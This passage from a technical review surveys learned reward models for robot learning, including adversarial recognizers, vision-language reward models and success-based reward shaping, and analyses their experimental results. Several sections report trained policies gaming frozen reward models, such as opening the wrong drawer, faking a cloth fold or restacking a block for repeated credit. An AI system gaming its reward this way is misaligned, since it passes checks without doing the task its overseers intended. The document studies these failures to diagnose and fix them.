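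The 2021 results, with nine times as much data per task, were less one-sided. Cloning beat guided play on Stack and Bring when all 54,000 recorded steps were for the main task. On Unstack-Stack, the ordinary adversarial agent learned to repeatedly take the blue block off the green one and put it back. The success rate did not reveal this, because each stack counted as a success. The researchers noticed it because they also had a hand-written reward for comparison.

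Another comparison tested whether practising the auxiliary tasks helps beyond the benefit of having more kinds of data. One version trained all the discriminators and policies but let only the main policy control the arm. It did clearly worse on stacking than the versions that practised every task. How the scheduler chose tasks mattered much less. Random choices alone worked about as well as random choices plus hand-written sequences, and slightly better than a learned scheduler. Guided play also reached the demonstrator's level on stacking with half the data, and with only every twentieth step of the data, though it took longer.

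### How much human design comes back

Guided play requires a person to name five auxiliary tasks, or six for Insert, which also uses Bring as an auxiliary task. So a person still supplies the knowledge that went into Reed and colleagues' staged reward, but as recordings instead of code. The person doesn't have to put the stages in order or decide how much reward each should earn, and the recordings can be reused. Of the 6,000 recorded steps for Stack, 5,000 were also used for other main tasks.

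Recording the parts separately takes some care. If a demonstrator shows how to open the gripper by opening it in mid-air, an arm holding the blue block above the green one will carry the blue block away before letting go, because that looks more like the demonstration. Ablett and colleagues therefore had the demonstrator spend about 2 seconds on another task before opening the gripper. A quarter of the gripper-opening dataset was then specific to one main task.

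The demonstrations came from policies trained on dense, hand-written rewards, one for each main and auxiliary task. The stacking reward had five terms, covering things like the block's distance from its target and when the gripper should close. The researchers describe many of these rewards as complex and hard to shape. The learner never received the hand-written rewards. People could probably have recorded the demonstrations instead, since 6,000 steps is only five minutes of movement.

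The experiments also provide little evidence about recognition from video. The discriminators received the demonstrator's actions and a list of 59 numbers describing the scene, 41 of which gave the blocks' exact positions and movements. Ablett and colleagues expect the method to carry over to images easily because it needs no hand-written reward, but they did not test this.

### Goals drawn from the agent's own experience

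An agent can also practise without anyone choosing the auxiliary tasks. *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) describes DISCERN, a method developed at DeepMind in which the agent keeps 1,024 images of things it has seen and tries to get back to them. As the agent becomes more skilled, it reaches new situations and adds images of them to the collection, so the goals become harder without a designed curriculum.

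To judge whether the agent has reached the goal, a second network receives the final image of each attempt and tries to pick the real goal out of five candidates, four of which are decoys. It learns from the same kind of contrastive loss that Giammarino and colleagues used, here with η = 0.2. If the final image's features have a similarity of 0.9 to the goal's and 0.1 to each decoy's, the network gives the goal a probability of 93%, compared with 20% for a random guess. The agent's reward is the final image's similarity to the goal, or 0 if that similarity is negative.

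The agent's policy and the network that guesses its goal both do better when the guess is right, unlike a policy and an adversarial discriminator, so the reward doesn't fade as the agent improves. The guessing network also learns to ignore what the agent can't control. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent matched the submarine's position in the goal image and ignored the fish, because the fish don't help the network guess which goal the agent was pursuing.

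DISCERN reached a large share of its goals in Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge. The alternatives, including an adversarial discriminator and a reward based on pixel distance, never reached their goals reliably. The learned reward was essential. Without it, an agent trained only on relabelled attempts, which treat wherever the agent ended up as its goal, reached 12% of goals in Seaquest and 11.4% in Montezuma's Revenge, about as many as random play.

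These goals were modest, however. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent only had to move the character to roughly the right spot within 50 steps, which is far from clearing a level. When a simulated arm had to handle a ball, neither DISCERN nor any alternative reached a meaningful share of goals. An agent that practises reaching states it has already seen may also take a very long time to come across a stack of blocks.

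### Exploring from examples of the goal alone

Aytar and colleagues' agent could find its way through a game using a reward that included no measure of success. In the stacking experiments, the ordinary adversarial agent's reward was highest for success, but the agent never succeeded. Later methods try to replace demonstrations with examples of the goal, which are much easier to collect.

Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, kept the scheduler but dropped the discriminator and replaced each set of demonstrations with examples of finished states, such as a gripped block or a lifted one. Each example gets a reward of 1, everything the agent does gets 0, and the value network learns which situations lead towards the examples. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) had already learned values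 from success examples without a separate classifier.

Removing the discriminator did not eliminate false positives, because the value network can make similar mistakes. Some agents headed for states whose value it overestimated, such as gripping both blocks at once. The remedy is to penalize any value estimate higher than the average for the success examples. If a finished state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and γ is 0.99, its value is 100, so a higher estimate for any other state must be wrong.

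On a physical arm, this method learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200. Without the auxiliary tasks and the penalty, it learned neither. People took under a minute to collect all the examples, 50 for each main or auxiliary task. Printed markers gave the robot the position of the drawer or door, so it did not have to recognize success from raw images.

In simulation, adding full demonstrations to the examples lowered the best performance. Ablett and colleagues suggest that this is because demonstrations reward intermediate steps as much as the finished task. An agent trained with the true sparse reward and the same scheduler never solved Unstack-Stack or Insert. Examples have an advantage over even a perfect success check because the value network learns from them what success looks like before the arm has achieved it.

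Recent systems with much stronger recognizers still give the robot extra help reaching its first successes. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which can judge success from images and a written task description. Few episodes are worth judging early in training, so the method also rewards the robot for following a generated example of the task. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) rewards staying close to earlier successes, which requires a known success signal.

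Liu, Tang and Eysenbach gave their agent one observation of the goal, with no reward, demonstrations or easier goals. The agent learned two sets of features, φ(s, a) for a situation s and an action a, and ψ(s′) for a later situation s′. Training made φ(s, a) · ψ(s′) high when s′ came later in the same episode and low when s′ was drawn at random from other experience. The agent then favoured actions with a high φ(s, a) · ψ(goal).

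The agent learned to reach the goal even though it had no data about the goal until it got there. On average, it first put the lid on the box after 3,197 attempts, moved the block between bins after 9,329 and inserted the peg after 15,895. Before its first success, it learned to move its hand, then to push objects, and then to pick them up. Agents trained with a dense, hand-written reward rarely reached the goal.

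Liu, Tang and Eysenbach could not fully explain why their method worked. Multiplying two sets of features seemed to matter, because exploration broke down when they used a single network instead. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, attribute the exploration to the learned features, which act as an implicit reward. This reward favours new situations until the agent reaches the goal, and then favours returning to it.

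The method does not always explore well. When given an impossible goal in a maze, the agent headed towards it, got stuck and left much of the maze unvisited. The method also needs a lot of practice by the standards of a physical robot. At 20 seconds an attempt, the first success would take about 18 hours for the lid and 88 hours for the peg.

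## Reward models trained once on many robot and human videos

PAKT's operator must record about 4,500 labelled frames for every new task, and an adversarial recognizer needs demonstrations or goal pictures for each one. A general reward model is meant to avoid this. A team trains it once on videos of many robots and people doing many tasks. The model then scores a robot's attempt at a new task, using video of the attempt and either a written instruction or a sample video. Usually nobody updates the model while the robot learns, so it is a frozen classifier on a much larger scale. Its broad training data might keep the robot from exploiting it, as happened with the frozen classifier in the block-stacking experiment.

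### Judging whether two videos show the same task

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, built an early version called DVD, short for Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator. It takes two videos and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether they show the same task. Unlike the discriminators described so far, it never trains on the agent's attempts. Each training step draws two videos of one task and one video of another, then adjusts the network to raise

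log D(first video, same task) + log(1 − D(first video, other task)).

The human videos come from Something-Something, a collection of 220,837 short clips of people performing 174 labelled actions. For their simulated tests, Chen, Nair and Finn used up to 15 of these actions and added 120 robot demonstrations of each of three tasks. A hand closing a drawer looks very different from a robot arm closing one, so the network should learn to rely on what happens to the drawer.

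A person sets a task by supplying a video of someone doing it. A second network predicts the video that would follow from each of many possible action sequences, and DVD scores each prediction by comparing it with the supplied video. The robot then carries out the highest-scoring sequence, without training a policy.

In a scene absent from training, a physical arm using DVD trained only on robot demonstrations closed a toy kitchen door in 5 of 20 attempts, no better than random movement. Adding human videos of six tasks to the training data raised this to 13. It also raised successes from 6 to 14 on a task absent from training, pushing a tissue box to the left. With human videos of twelve tasks, the arm succeeded only 10 times on the door and 9 on the box, so the best result depends partly on knowing how many tasks to include.

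DVD's negative examples show other tasks, not failed attempts at the same task, so a robot that reaches for the door and just misses could still get a high score.

### Making failures out of successful recordings

Large robot datasets also contain few failures. Open X-Embodiment, which pools about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, consists almost entirely of successful demonstrations. A model trained on them could give every recording the highest score and nearly always be right.

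Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, created the missing failures from the same recordings in two ways:

- They changed the instruction. If a video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot, it only partly fulfils an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, and it doesn't fulfil an instruction to clean the pot at all. Language models proposed the new instructions and a vision-language model checked them.
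- They cut the video short, so that it ended before the robot had finished.

The first method resembles the wrong-instruction negatives that Żołna and colleagues used in BabyAI.

Lee and colleagues added robot attempts that people had scored, then trained two vision-language models on about 45,000 episodes. The models output one rating from 1 to 5 at the end of an episode: 1 means no relevant change, 2 a small change, 3 good progress with a major requirement missing, 4 a single minor requirement missing, and 5 a finished task.

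On 2,831 test episodes that people had checked, the larger model's ratings were off by an average of 0.67 levels. This was the lowest error among 22 models, slightly below GPT-5 mini's 0.69. The general-purpose models in the comparison date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Accuracy varied between robots, and the average error on one two-armed robot was 1.39 levels.

Training without the manufactured failures raised the smaller model's error from 0.85 to 1.45. On the one group of test episodes with naturally occurring failures, its error stayed at about 0.80 either way, because the training data already included real failures of that kind.

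A five-level rating also seems to work better as a learned reward than pass or fail. In simulation, policies trained on learned progress ratings did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's exact success signal, while policies trained on learned pass/fail rewards did clearly worse. Presumably, confusing a 4 with a 5 does less harm than confusing a fail with a pass.

### Learning from comparisons

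The model in *Robometer* scores every frame. Its training data include more than a million recordings, from 21 kinds of robot and from people, and many of them show failures. It starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and learns three outputs together:

- Progress: in a demonstration of T frames, the target for frame t is t/T.
- Success: the target is 1 for the last frame of a demonstration and 0 for earlier ones.
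- Preference: given two videos and an instruction, the model predicts which video fulfils the instruction better.

The preference output lets the model learn from failed attempts. It is hard to say what progress score frame 40 of a failed attempt deserves, but a successful demonstration is clearly better. Other pairs compare a demonstration with a video of a different task, or with a copy of itself in which part of the action runs backwards. Fixed rules determine which video in each pair is better, whereas people compared the clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. Every video has exactly eight frames during training, so the model can't use length to tell which one is better.

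The progress target is based on elapsed time. If a person hesitates for 10 seconds of a 30-second demonstration, the target rises by a third of its full range while nothing changes on the table. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, raise a similar objection to rewards based on the number of frames left until the goal, because people in everyday videos often pause or switch to something else.

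One alternative trains a network, one task at a time, to predict how points on an object will move in the next frame. The robot gets a higher reward when the object moves in the predicted direction. If it misses a microwave's handle and pulls, it gets no reward because the door hasn't moved.

### Turning the probability of a word into a reward

A team can also use an ordinary vision-language model as a reward model without training it on rewards. Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles the frames of a recording and prompts the model to estimate how complete the task is in each one. Shuffling prevents the model from giving a good answer just by raising its estimate with each frame. GVL works with some proprietary models but poorly with open ones.

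Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that open models understand the videos but are bad at writing precise numbers. Their method therefore doesn't ask for a number. The prompt contains the video, a statement that the robot in it completes the task, and a request to decide whether the statement is true. The reward is the log-probability that the model's next word is "True":

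rₜ = log P("True" | video up to step t, instruction).

Suppose this probability is 0.01 when the arm starts moving, 0.2 when it grips the block and 0.9 when the block is in place. The reward is the logarithm of the probability, so it rises from −4.6 to −1.6 and then to −0.1. As in VICE, the logarithm makes early progress visible in the reward. Gripping the block accounts for 3.0 of the total rise of 4.5, although the probability is still only 0.2.

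The score depends on the instruction as well as the video. On 150 successful recordings, the average reward was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks, so the typical probability was about 29 times lower with the wrong instructions. In a matching test with 20 tasks, 42% of TOPReward's normalized score went to the correct pairs of video and instruction, compared with 15% for Robometer and 5% expected by chance.

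TOPReward is also sensitive to the prompt's format. When Chen, Harrison and colleagues wrapped the same prompt in the format chat assistants use, the correlation between the score and the order of the frames fell from 0.95 to 0.50. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines a related weakness, in which paraphrasing the instruction changes the reward for the same recording.

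The researchers did no reward training, but success labels still influenced the design. They chose the word "True" because its probability differed most between episodes labeled as successes and those labeled as failures.

### Measuring progress through mistakes

Researchers often test progress scores by checking whether they rise over time, usually with value-order correlation, which equals 1 if every frame scores higher than the one before. On 497 successful recordings, TOPReward reached 0.94 with an open model of 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.86 for Robometer and 0.32 for GVL with the same open model. But a score that only tracked elapsed time would get 1, and the measure penalizes a reward model for correctly lowering its score when the robot drops something.

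Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, built a benchmark that includes such setbacks. It has 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Labels mark each stage of the task and each mistake, such as closing the gripper on nothing. The target score falls during a mistake and rises again as the robot recovers.

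Their own estimator, REMORA, assigns a probability to each of 201 progress levels, then selects the peak closest to its previous estimate. If two stages of the task look alike, half the probability might lie near 0.2 and half near 0.8. Averaging would give 0.5, which matches neither stage. If the previous estimate was 0.25, REMORA would select the peak near 0.2.

On the bottle task, REMORA's average error was 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 6.0 when the researchers used the median of the same probabilities. An earlier estimator, SARM, had an error of 3.5 but ordered the frames slightly more accurately.

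Only 26 of the 316 test recordings contain a mistake, so the test has few examples of the cases that matter most. Every recording also ends in success, so the benchmark can't show whether an estimator would count a failed attempt as a success. Wang, Niu and colleagues trained both estimators on the tasks being tested and did not test general models such as Robometer.

### Why a good success detector can give bad rewards

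Chen, Harrison and colleagues tested whether general models can tell success from failure, using 279 recordings, 150 of them successes. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| TOPReward, 32-billion-parameter model | 0.965 |
| TOPReward, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.939 |
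| Robometer | 0.930 |
| GVL, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.728 |

With so few recordings, the difference between 0.939 and 0.930 means little. TOPReward's figures also combine two scores, each rescaled using the average and spread of that score over the whole test set. For a robot in training, those values would have to be fixed in advance, because its mix of successes and failures keeps changing.

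The AUC also does not depend on how common success is, whereas the accuracy of a reward does. Suppose a robot succeeds in 5% of its episodes, and a detector accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures. In 1,000 episodes:

- The robot succeeds 50 times, and the detector rewards 45 of these successes.
- It fails 950 times, and the detector rewards about 48 of these failures.

Only 49% of the rewarded episodes are successes. A starting success rate of 5% is realistic, since one of the policies that Lee and colleagues trained with RoboReward started at that rate.

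The harm depends on which failures get rewarded. If the errors are random, a success still earns 0.9 on average and a failure 0.05, so training still favours success and the false rewards mostly add noise. But if all 48 false positives come from one behaviour, such as picking up the wrong toy, and the detector accepts it every time, the robot earns 1.0 for the wrong toy and an average of 0.9 for the right one. Training then favours the wrong toy, even though the detector's overall error rates are the same.

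### Training robots on the scores

Lee and colleagues used RoboReward to improve a policy on a physical arm in two settings that were not in the reward model's training data. The table gives success rates over 20 trials. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a general model that Google trained for robotics. The person gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
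|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward produced large improvements without anyone labelling the attempts, but a sparse reward from a person still worked better. RoboReward also saved little work on a single task. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per episode, so there were at least 86 episodes. At 5 seconds per answer, a person could label 100 episodes in less than ten minutes. The saving would matter more for a robot that practised many tasks or worked unattended.

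Robometer's developers report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times as high as the best alternative across several uses, including reinforcement learning. In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results when they compared Robometer with a sparse success signal and with their own reward model. They trained a two-armed robot to open a drawer, pick up an eraser, pass an object between its hands and fold clothes. The table shows total successes across all four tasks, out of 120 trials. The starting policy succeeded 19 times.

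| Practice episodes per task | Sparse success signal | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32 | 37 | 54 |
| 60 | 49 | 48 | 78 |
| 90 | 64 | 54 | 102 |

Robometer was slightly ahead of the sparse signal at first, then fell behind. Most of the final difference came from passing an object between hands, where Robometer had 5 successes out of 30 and the sparse signal had 14. Robometer stayed slightly ahead on folding clothes, which the robot seldom completed in full by chance, with 9 successes to 7.

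RARM needs one successful recording of each task, but its network is trained once, on ordinary videos without robot data or reward labels. It compares the robot's last five frames with every part of the recording to estimate the robot's progress. The robot earns a reward of 1 if the match is strong enough and lies further along the recording than any earlier match, and 0 otherwise. As with the checkpoints in Aytar and colleagues' Atari experiments, the robot can't collect more reward by staying in one place.

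RARM's requirement that a match be confident seems important. Yang, Wang and colleagues used RARM, Robometer and GVL to score one successful and one failed attempt at folding a cloth, rewarding only new progress in each case. The failure received half as much reward as the success with RARM, 88% as much with Robometer and 97% as much with GVL. Without the confidence requirement, RARM gave the failure nearly twice as much as the success. However, this is only one pair of recordings. In the paper's simulated experiments, all the methods also received the task's success signal, so those runs do not test whether a learned reward can replace it.

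*Large Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulation. Progress scores from a specialized vision-language model improved a policy first trained by imitation, but it still performed worse than a policy trained with the environment's own reward.

A safer use of these scores is to decide which parts of existing demonstrations to copy most closely. Chen, Harrison and colleagues gave more weight to actions after which TOPReward's score rose. This beat ordinary behavioural cloning on all six physical tasks, and raised successes at putting a doll in a box from 7 to 10 out of 10. The robot only copied recorded actions, so it couldn't search through practice for behaviour that wrongly scored well.

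### How success and exploitation can rise together

Reinforcement learning does carry out that search. In an experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained only on a vision-language model's judgments of success collected high rewards from false positives and never solved the task.

Verghese and Atkeson found a similar problem with VIP, a reward model trained on many human videos that scores how close a scene is to a goal picture. In one run, a robot meant to fold a cloth skipped the first corner, moved its hand to where it would be after a finished fold, and stopped. Across three runs, training with VIP lowered success from 45% to 8%, while their own reward based on object motion raised it to 73%.

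In the drawer experiment in *CriticHack*, the robot succeeded more often after training but also opened the wrong drawer more often, so the team could not have spotted the problem from a falling success rate. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
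|---|---|---|
| Simulator's success signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The explanation starts from a standard result about training that penalizes a policy for moving far from its starting behaviour. Under the best policy for this objective, the frequency of each outcome is

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(reward / β),

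where a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began. Suppose 17% of episodes are successes that score 0.60, 14% open the wrong drawer and score 0.55, and the remaining 69% achieve little and score 0.10. With β = 0.5, the new shares are 31%, 23% and 46%. Success has the highest score, but the wrong drawer also becomes more common, because both outcomes replace failures that score much lower.

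Robometer's AUC was 0.850 on all the starting policy's episodes but only 0.539 for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures, which is barely better than guessing. The overall figure was much higher because five out of six failures were of other, more obvious kinds. Lee and colleagues found in simulation that more accurate reward models generally trained better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The drawer results show that a reward model that is accurate on average can still miss the one failure that training makes more common.

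*CriticHack* also used the rule to predict which of three arrangements would lead to exploitation when a robot had to stack a particular cube with a decoy nearby. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and did not increase them in the other two. On a physical arm, policies trained in simulation with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy and 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's success signal.

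The fix in the last row of the table redraws each video so that every object the instruction does not name stays in its starting position. A robot that pulls the wrong drawer then appears to move nothing, so it no longer gets credit for progress. This needs no success labels, but it requires locating all the objects and redrawing the scene. Both are easy in a simulator but not with a camera in a real room.

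An adversarial recognizer might have handled the wrong drawer differently, because it would have been trained on those episodes as negative examples. The reward models in *CriticHack* stayed frozen, as did RoboReward on the physical arm. Yang, Wang and colleagues mention PROGRESSOR, an earlier progress model that is refined on recordings of the robot's own practice. Doing this with a general model would require retraining it for each task. It would also bring back false negatives, unless someone separated the robot's successes from its failures.

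### Rewarding frames that a video model expects

Another alternative to adversarial training is to reward the agent when its video looks likely to a model of expert behaviour. Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, extended this idea to agents that look different from the expert. Their method, XIPER, has three steps:

1. Train a video-prediction model on expert recordings, so that it gives a probability for each new frame based on up to 16 earlier ones.
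2. Train a translation network to redraw the agent's frames in the expert's style, for example by turning a grey figure orange. This uses recordings of both figures moving at random.
3. Freeze both networks. Translate the agent's recent frames and reward it with the log-probability of the latest one, plus a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations.

With T for the translation network and oₜ for the agent's frame at step t, the reward is

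rₜ = log p(T(oₜ) | T(oₜ₋₁₆), …, T(oₜ₋₁)) + exploration bonus.

Unlike a discriminator's reward, this reward doesn't fall when the agent produces good frames more often. But because the prediction model is frozen, the reward also won't adjust if the agent finds frames that are easy to predict but useless for the task, as might happen if it stands still. The exploration bonus may help prevent this, since removing it made performance much worse on a running task, though better on some others.

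Yang, Zu and colleagues tested XIPER on eleven simulated tasks in which the agent had a different colour or a thicker body than the expert. XIPER beat two adversarial methods and an earlier video-prediction reward on most tasks. The adversarial methods learned unstably and performed poorly, even with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as XIPER. The comparison did not include Giammarino and colleagues' contrastive method, which had performed well despite a change in lighting.

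XIPER also keeps some adversarial training, because its translation network is trained against a second network that scores its output. This happens before the agent starts learning, so the reward stays fixed. The expert videos came from agents already trained by reinforcement learning, and the method needs 50 episodes of each kind of recording for every task, so unlike Robometer, it is not a general reward model.

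In a final test, the researchers trained XIPER's prediction model on videos of a simulated robot arm reaching for a target, then used it to score recordings of a physical arm moving at random. The scores closely tracked the true task reward, but the researchers did not train a policy on the physical arm.

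## Fine-tuning pretrained robot policies with and without a success signal

A policy that already completes its task in some attempts can supply its own examples of success, as long as something identifies the successful ones. Many robot policies now succeed some of the time before reinforcement learning begins, because teams first train them on large collections of demonstrations.

Two systems from 2026 use discriminators to fine-tune pretrained robot policies. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine) keeps the sparse task reward and uses a discriminator to add credit for progress. *TAD* (trajectory-only adversarial distillation, by Zhu and Wang) trains a robot without any task reward, using a discriminator that compares its movements with a teacher's.

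### Learning from successes and failures

Success visitation matching (SVM) works as follows:

1. Run the current policy for one episode.
2. Use the success signal to file the episode under successes or failures.
3. Train a discriminator f to output 1 for steps from successes and 0 for steps from failures.
4. Update the policy with a reward that combines the success signal and the discriminator's log-odds, then repeat.

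The reward is

r(s, a) = r_out(s) + λ · clip_β( log [w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a)] ).

The first term, r_out, is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The ratio compares how often successful episodes (w⁺) and failed ones (w⁻) include action a in situation s. The clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β, and λ sets the weight of the clipped term.

Visits to individual camera images can't be counted, so the method uses the discriminator's log-odds in place of the logarithm of the ratio. Training maximizes the same objective as in adversarial imitation, with successes replacing demonstrations and failures replacing the agent's data. The paper's "arg min" should be "arg max", because minimizing the objective would push the scores of successes towards 0.

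Suppose a certain grasp appears in 90% of successes and 30% of failures. The ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm is 1.10, regardless of how often the robot succeeds. An adversarial recognizer that used the same successes as positive examples would compare them with everything the robot does, not just its failures. The table shows both log-odds before any weighting.

| Robot's success rate | Successes against failures | Successes against all attempts |
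|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.07 |

The success signal prevents the adversarial reward's usual decline by moving each new success to the positive side.

Tsao and colleagues tested the effect of such mislabelling in a simulated can-moving task by deliberately putting successes among the negatives. The robot learned more slowly as the share of successes among the negatives grew. This supports the account of false negatives that Żołna and colleagues gave for grid worlds.

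The discriminator's training also has to sample successes and failures equally. If it sampled them in proportion to their numbers, the discriminator would give the grasp a score of 0.25 instead of 0.75 for a robot with a 10% success rate. On seven kitchen tasks, proportional sampling lowered the average result only slightly, but equal sampling was essential on three of them.

*SRPO* (2025) also turns a robot's own successes into a progress reward. It compares each failed attempt with successes from the same training batch, using features from a world model (a network that predicts how a scene will develop).

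### Why the progress reward preserves the goal

Extra reward for progress can lead an agent to hover near its goal without finishing. Tsao and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under the SVM reward avoids this in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The proof allows the starting situation to vary.

The theorem also assumes that situations and actions are countable and that w⁺ and w⁻ come from counting visits at each time step. Under these assumptions, any policy that maximizes the SVM reward also maximizes the chance of success, for any positive λ and β and any earlier set of episodes.

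The proof depends on whether the robot can still succeed in the time left:

- If it can't, no successful episode has ever passed through its situation at that point. The logarithm is therefore −∞, which the clip raises to −β, and the robot loses λβ at every remaining step.
- If it can, some route leads to success. Each step on that route costs at most λβ, and success adds 1.

With λβ = 1 and ten steps left, a dead end returns −10, while any successful route returns at least −9. The proof works backwards from the last step to show that the best policy never enters a dead end. A robot that can still succeed at the last step must be in a successful state, so avoiding dead ends guarantees success.

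The clip limits the penalty on new ways to complete the task, which also have w⁺ = 0 at first and would otherwise seem infinitely bad. In the experiments, however, the limit was 20, which a discriminator reaches only if its output is within about two billionths of 0 or 1.

The argument fails when outcomes are random. A careless grasp that holds one time in ten will appear in some successes, so it does not get the lowest score, even though a careful grasp would succeed more often. Physical robots are never fully deterministic, and a neural network only approximates the ratio, so the theorem does not cover the robot experiments. The theorem also guarantees only that the best policy finishes within the episode, not that it finishes quickly.

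### How much faster the robots learned

Tsao and colleagues tested SVM in simulation and on a physical WidowX arm. One of the policies was π₀, a 3.3-billion-parameter vision-language-action model (VLA) that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions.

| Setting | Success with SVM | Success reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| 16 kitchen tasks in the LIBERO simulator | Over 80%, averaged by scene | Slower, or a lower final rate |
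| 3 tasks of moving objects into a cabinet in the RoboCasa simulator | About 90% | No improvement |
| π₀ on 4 LIBERO tasks | 90% in about half as many steps | Also reached 90% |
| 3 tasks on the physical arm | Over 80% | No improvement on 2 of the 3 |

A person supplied the success signal for the physical arm, which learned to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. Each training run took 60 to 90 minutes, and each reported success rate came from 20 trials. In simulation, the discriminator received the robot's actions along with either the images or features the pretrained policy had extracted from them, so it could learn how the objects should look as well as how the arm should move.

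On the kitchen tasks, SVM also beat several other ways of adding reward, including progress estimates from a frozen vision-language model. The closest comparison was an adversarial method that also received the success reward. It used only the successes among the pretrained policy's first 20 attempts as positive examples and treated all later attempts as negatives.

This comparison favours SVM because the adversarial method had very few positives as well as mislabelled negatives. The pretrained policy's success rate ranged from 1% to 55% and averaged 21%, so 20 attempts would produce about four successes on a typical task. At 1%, there is an 82% chance that they produce none. The results don't show whether the shortage of positives or the mislabelled negatives did more harm.

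Tsao and colleagues discuss VICE as related work and say that SVM outperforms earlier reward-shaping methods, but their experiments do not include VICE. The experiments therefore don't show how much SVM improves on a recognizer that starts with hundreds of success images.

When demonstrations were plentiful, the success signal made little difference. On two simulated tasks with 200 demonstrations each, Ho and Ermon's method learned without a task reward and did about as well as SVM. Both did much better than training on the success reward alone. The policy started from scratch and never succeeded at first, so both discriminators began with nearly the same positives and negatives. Tsao and colleagues also suggest that the tasks were simple enough for a few examples to show what success looked like.

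### Imitating a teacher through its joint positions

Zhu and Wang designed TAD for a case where somebody else owns the best policy. The owner might let customers run the policy and record what it does, but not inspect its weights or find out how likely it would be to choose another robot's actions. A customer could then use the recordings to train a second policy, called the student.

The student and teacher were both versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with 7 billion parameters. In the ManiSkill simulator, they had to put an object on a plate in randomly arranged scenes. The teacher performed 1,280 episodes before the student started training. Zhu and Wang took ten snapshots of the robot's eight joint positions from each episode, 12,800 in total.

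The discriminator learns to tell these snapshots from the student's recent ones, and its log-odds are the reward. Training uses GRPO, an algorithm that compares a group of attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns a total reward of Rᵢ, its actions become more or less likely according to

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group average) / (group standard deviation + 0.000001).

Attempts above the average have a positive A, so their actions become more likely. Every attempt runs for 80 steps, which removes the incentive to prolong or shorten an episode.

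The table shows results over 256 evaluation episodes per policy. A round consists of 256 practice episodes followed by training.

| Policy | Success at any point | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Student before TAD | 26.2% | 20.3% |
| TAD after 150 rounds | 68.8% | 46.5% |
| TAD after 280 rounds | 66.4% | 44.1% |
| TAD after 300 rounds, with four passes over the data per round from round 151 | 76.6% | 58.6% |
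| Student whose actions the teacher scored, after 60 rounds | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Teacher | 93.8% | 77.3% |

The best TAD student came close to the one that learned from the teacher's own scores, but it needed 76,800 practice episodes, compared with 15,360 for the other student. With 256 evaluation episodes, each success rate is uncertain by about 5 or 6 points, so the improvement over the starting policy is far too large to be due to chance in the evaluation.

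However, Zhu and Wang did not repeat the training with different random seeds, and the best student continued from the 150-round one. They tested only one task and one type of student. They did not try behavioural cloning on the teacher's recordings, so a simpler method might have worked as well.

TAD's policy receives images, but its discriminator does not. It therefore provides only indirect evidence about recognizing goals from video.

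*DistAL* (2026) rewards observations that resemble the pretrained policy's training data, without using a discriminator. It measures the distance from each observation to its nearest neighbours in that data, using features from an existing image network. This distance replaces the success or failure reward because straying from familiar situations often predicts failure. But a robot can also fail in a familiar-looking scene or succeed in an unfamiliar one.

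### Why discriminator accuracy can mislead

In TAD's first configuration, the discriminator received actions as well as joint positions and soon classified 99.8% of its data correctly. The student's success rate fell slightly to 25.4%.

As with the pixel discriminators in block stacking, a discriminator that separates student from teacher almost perfectly may barely distinguish the student's better attempts from its worse ones. GRPO makes this worse by amplifying small differences in reward, whether or not they reflect better attempts. Total rewards of 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001 produce almost the same updates as totals of 3, 2 and 1.

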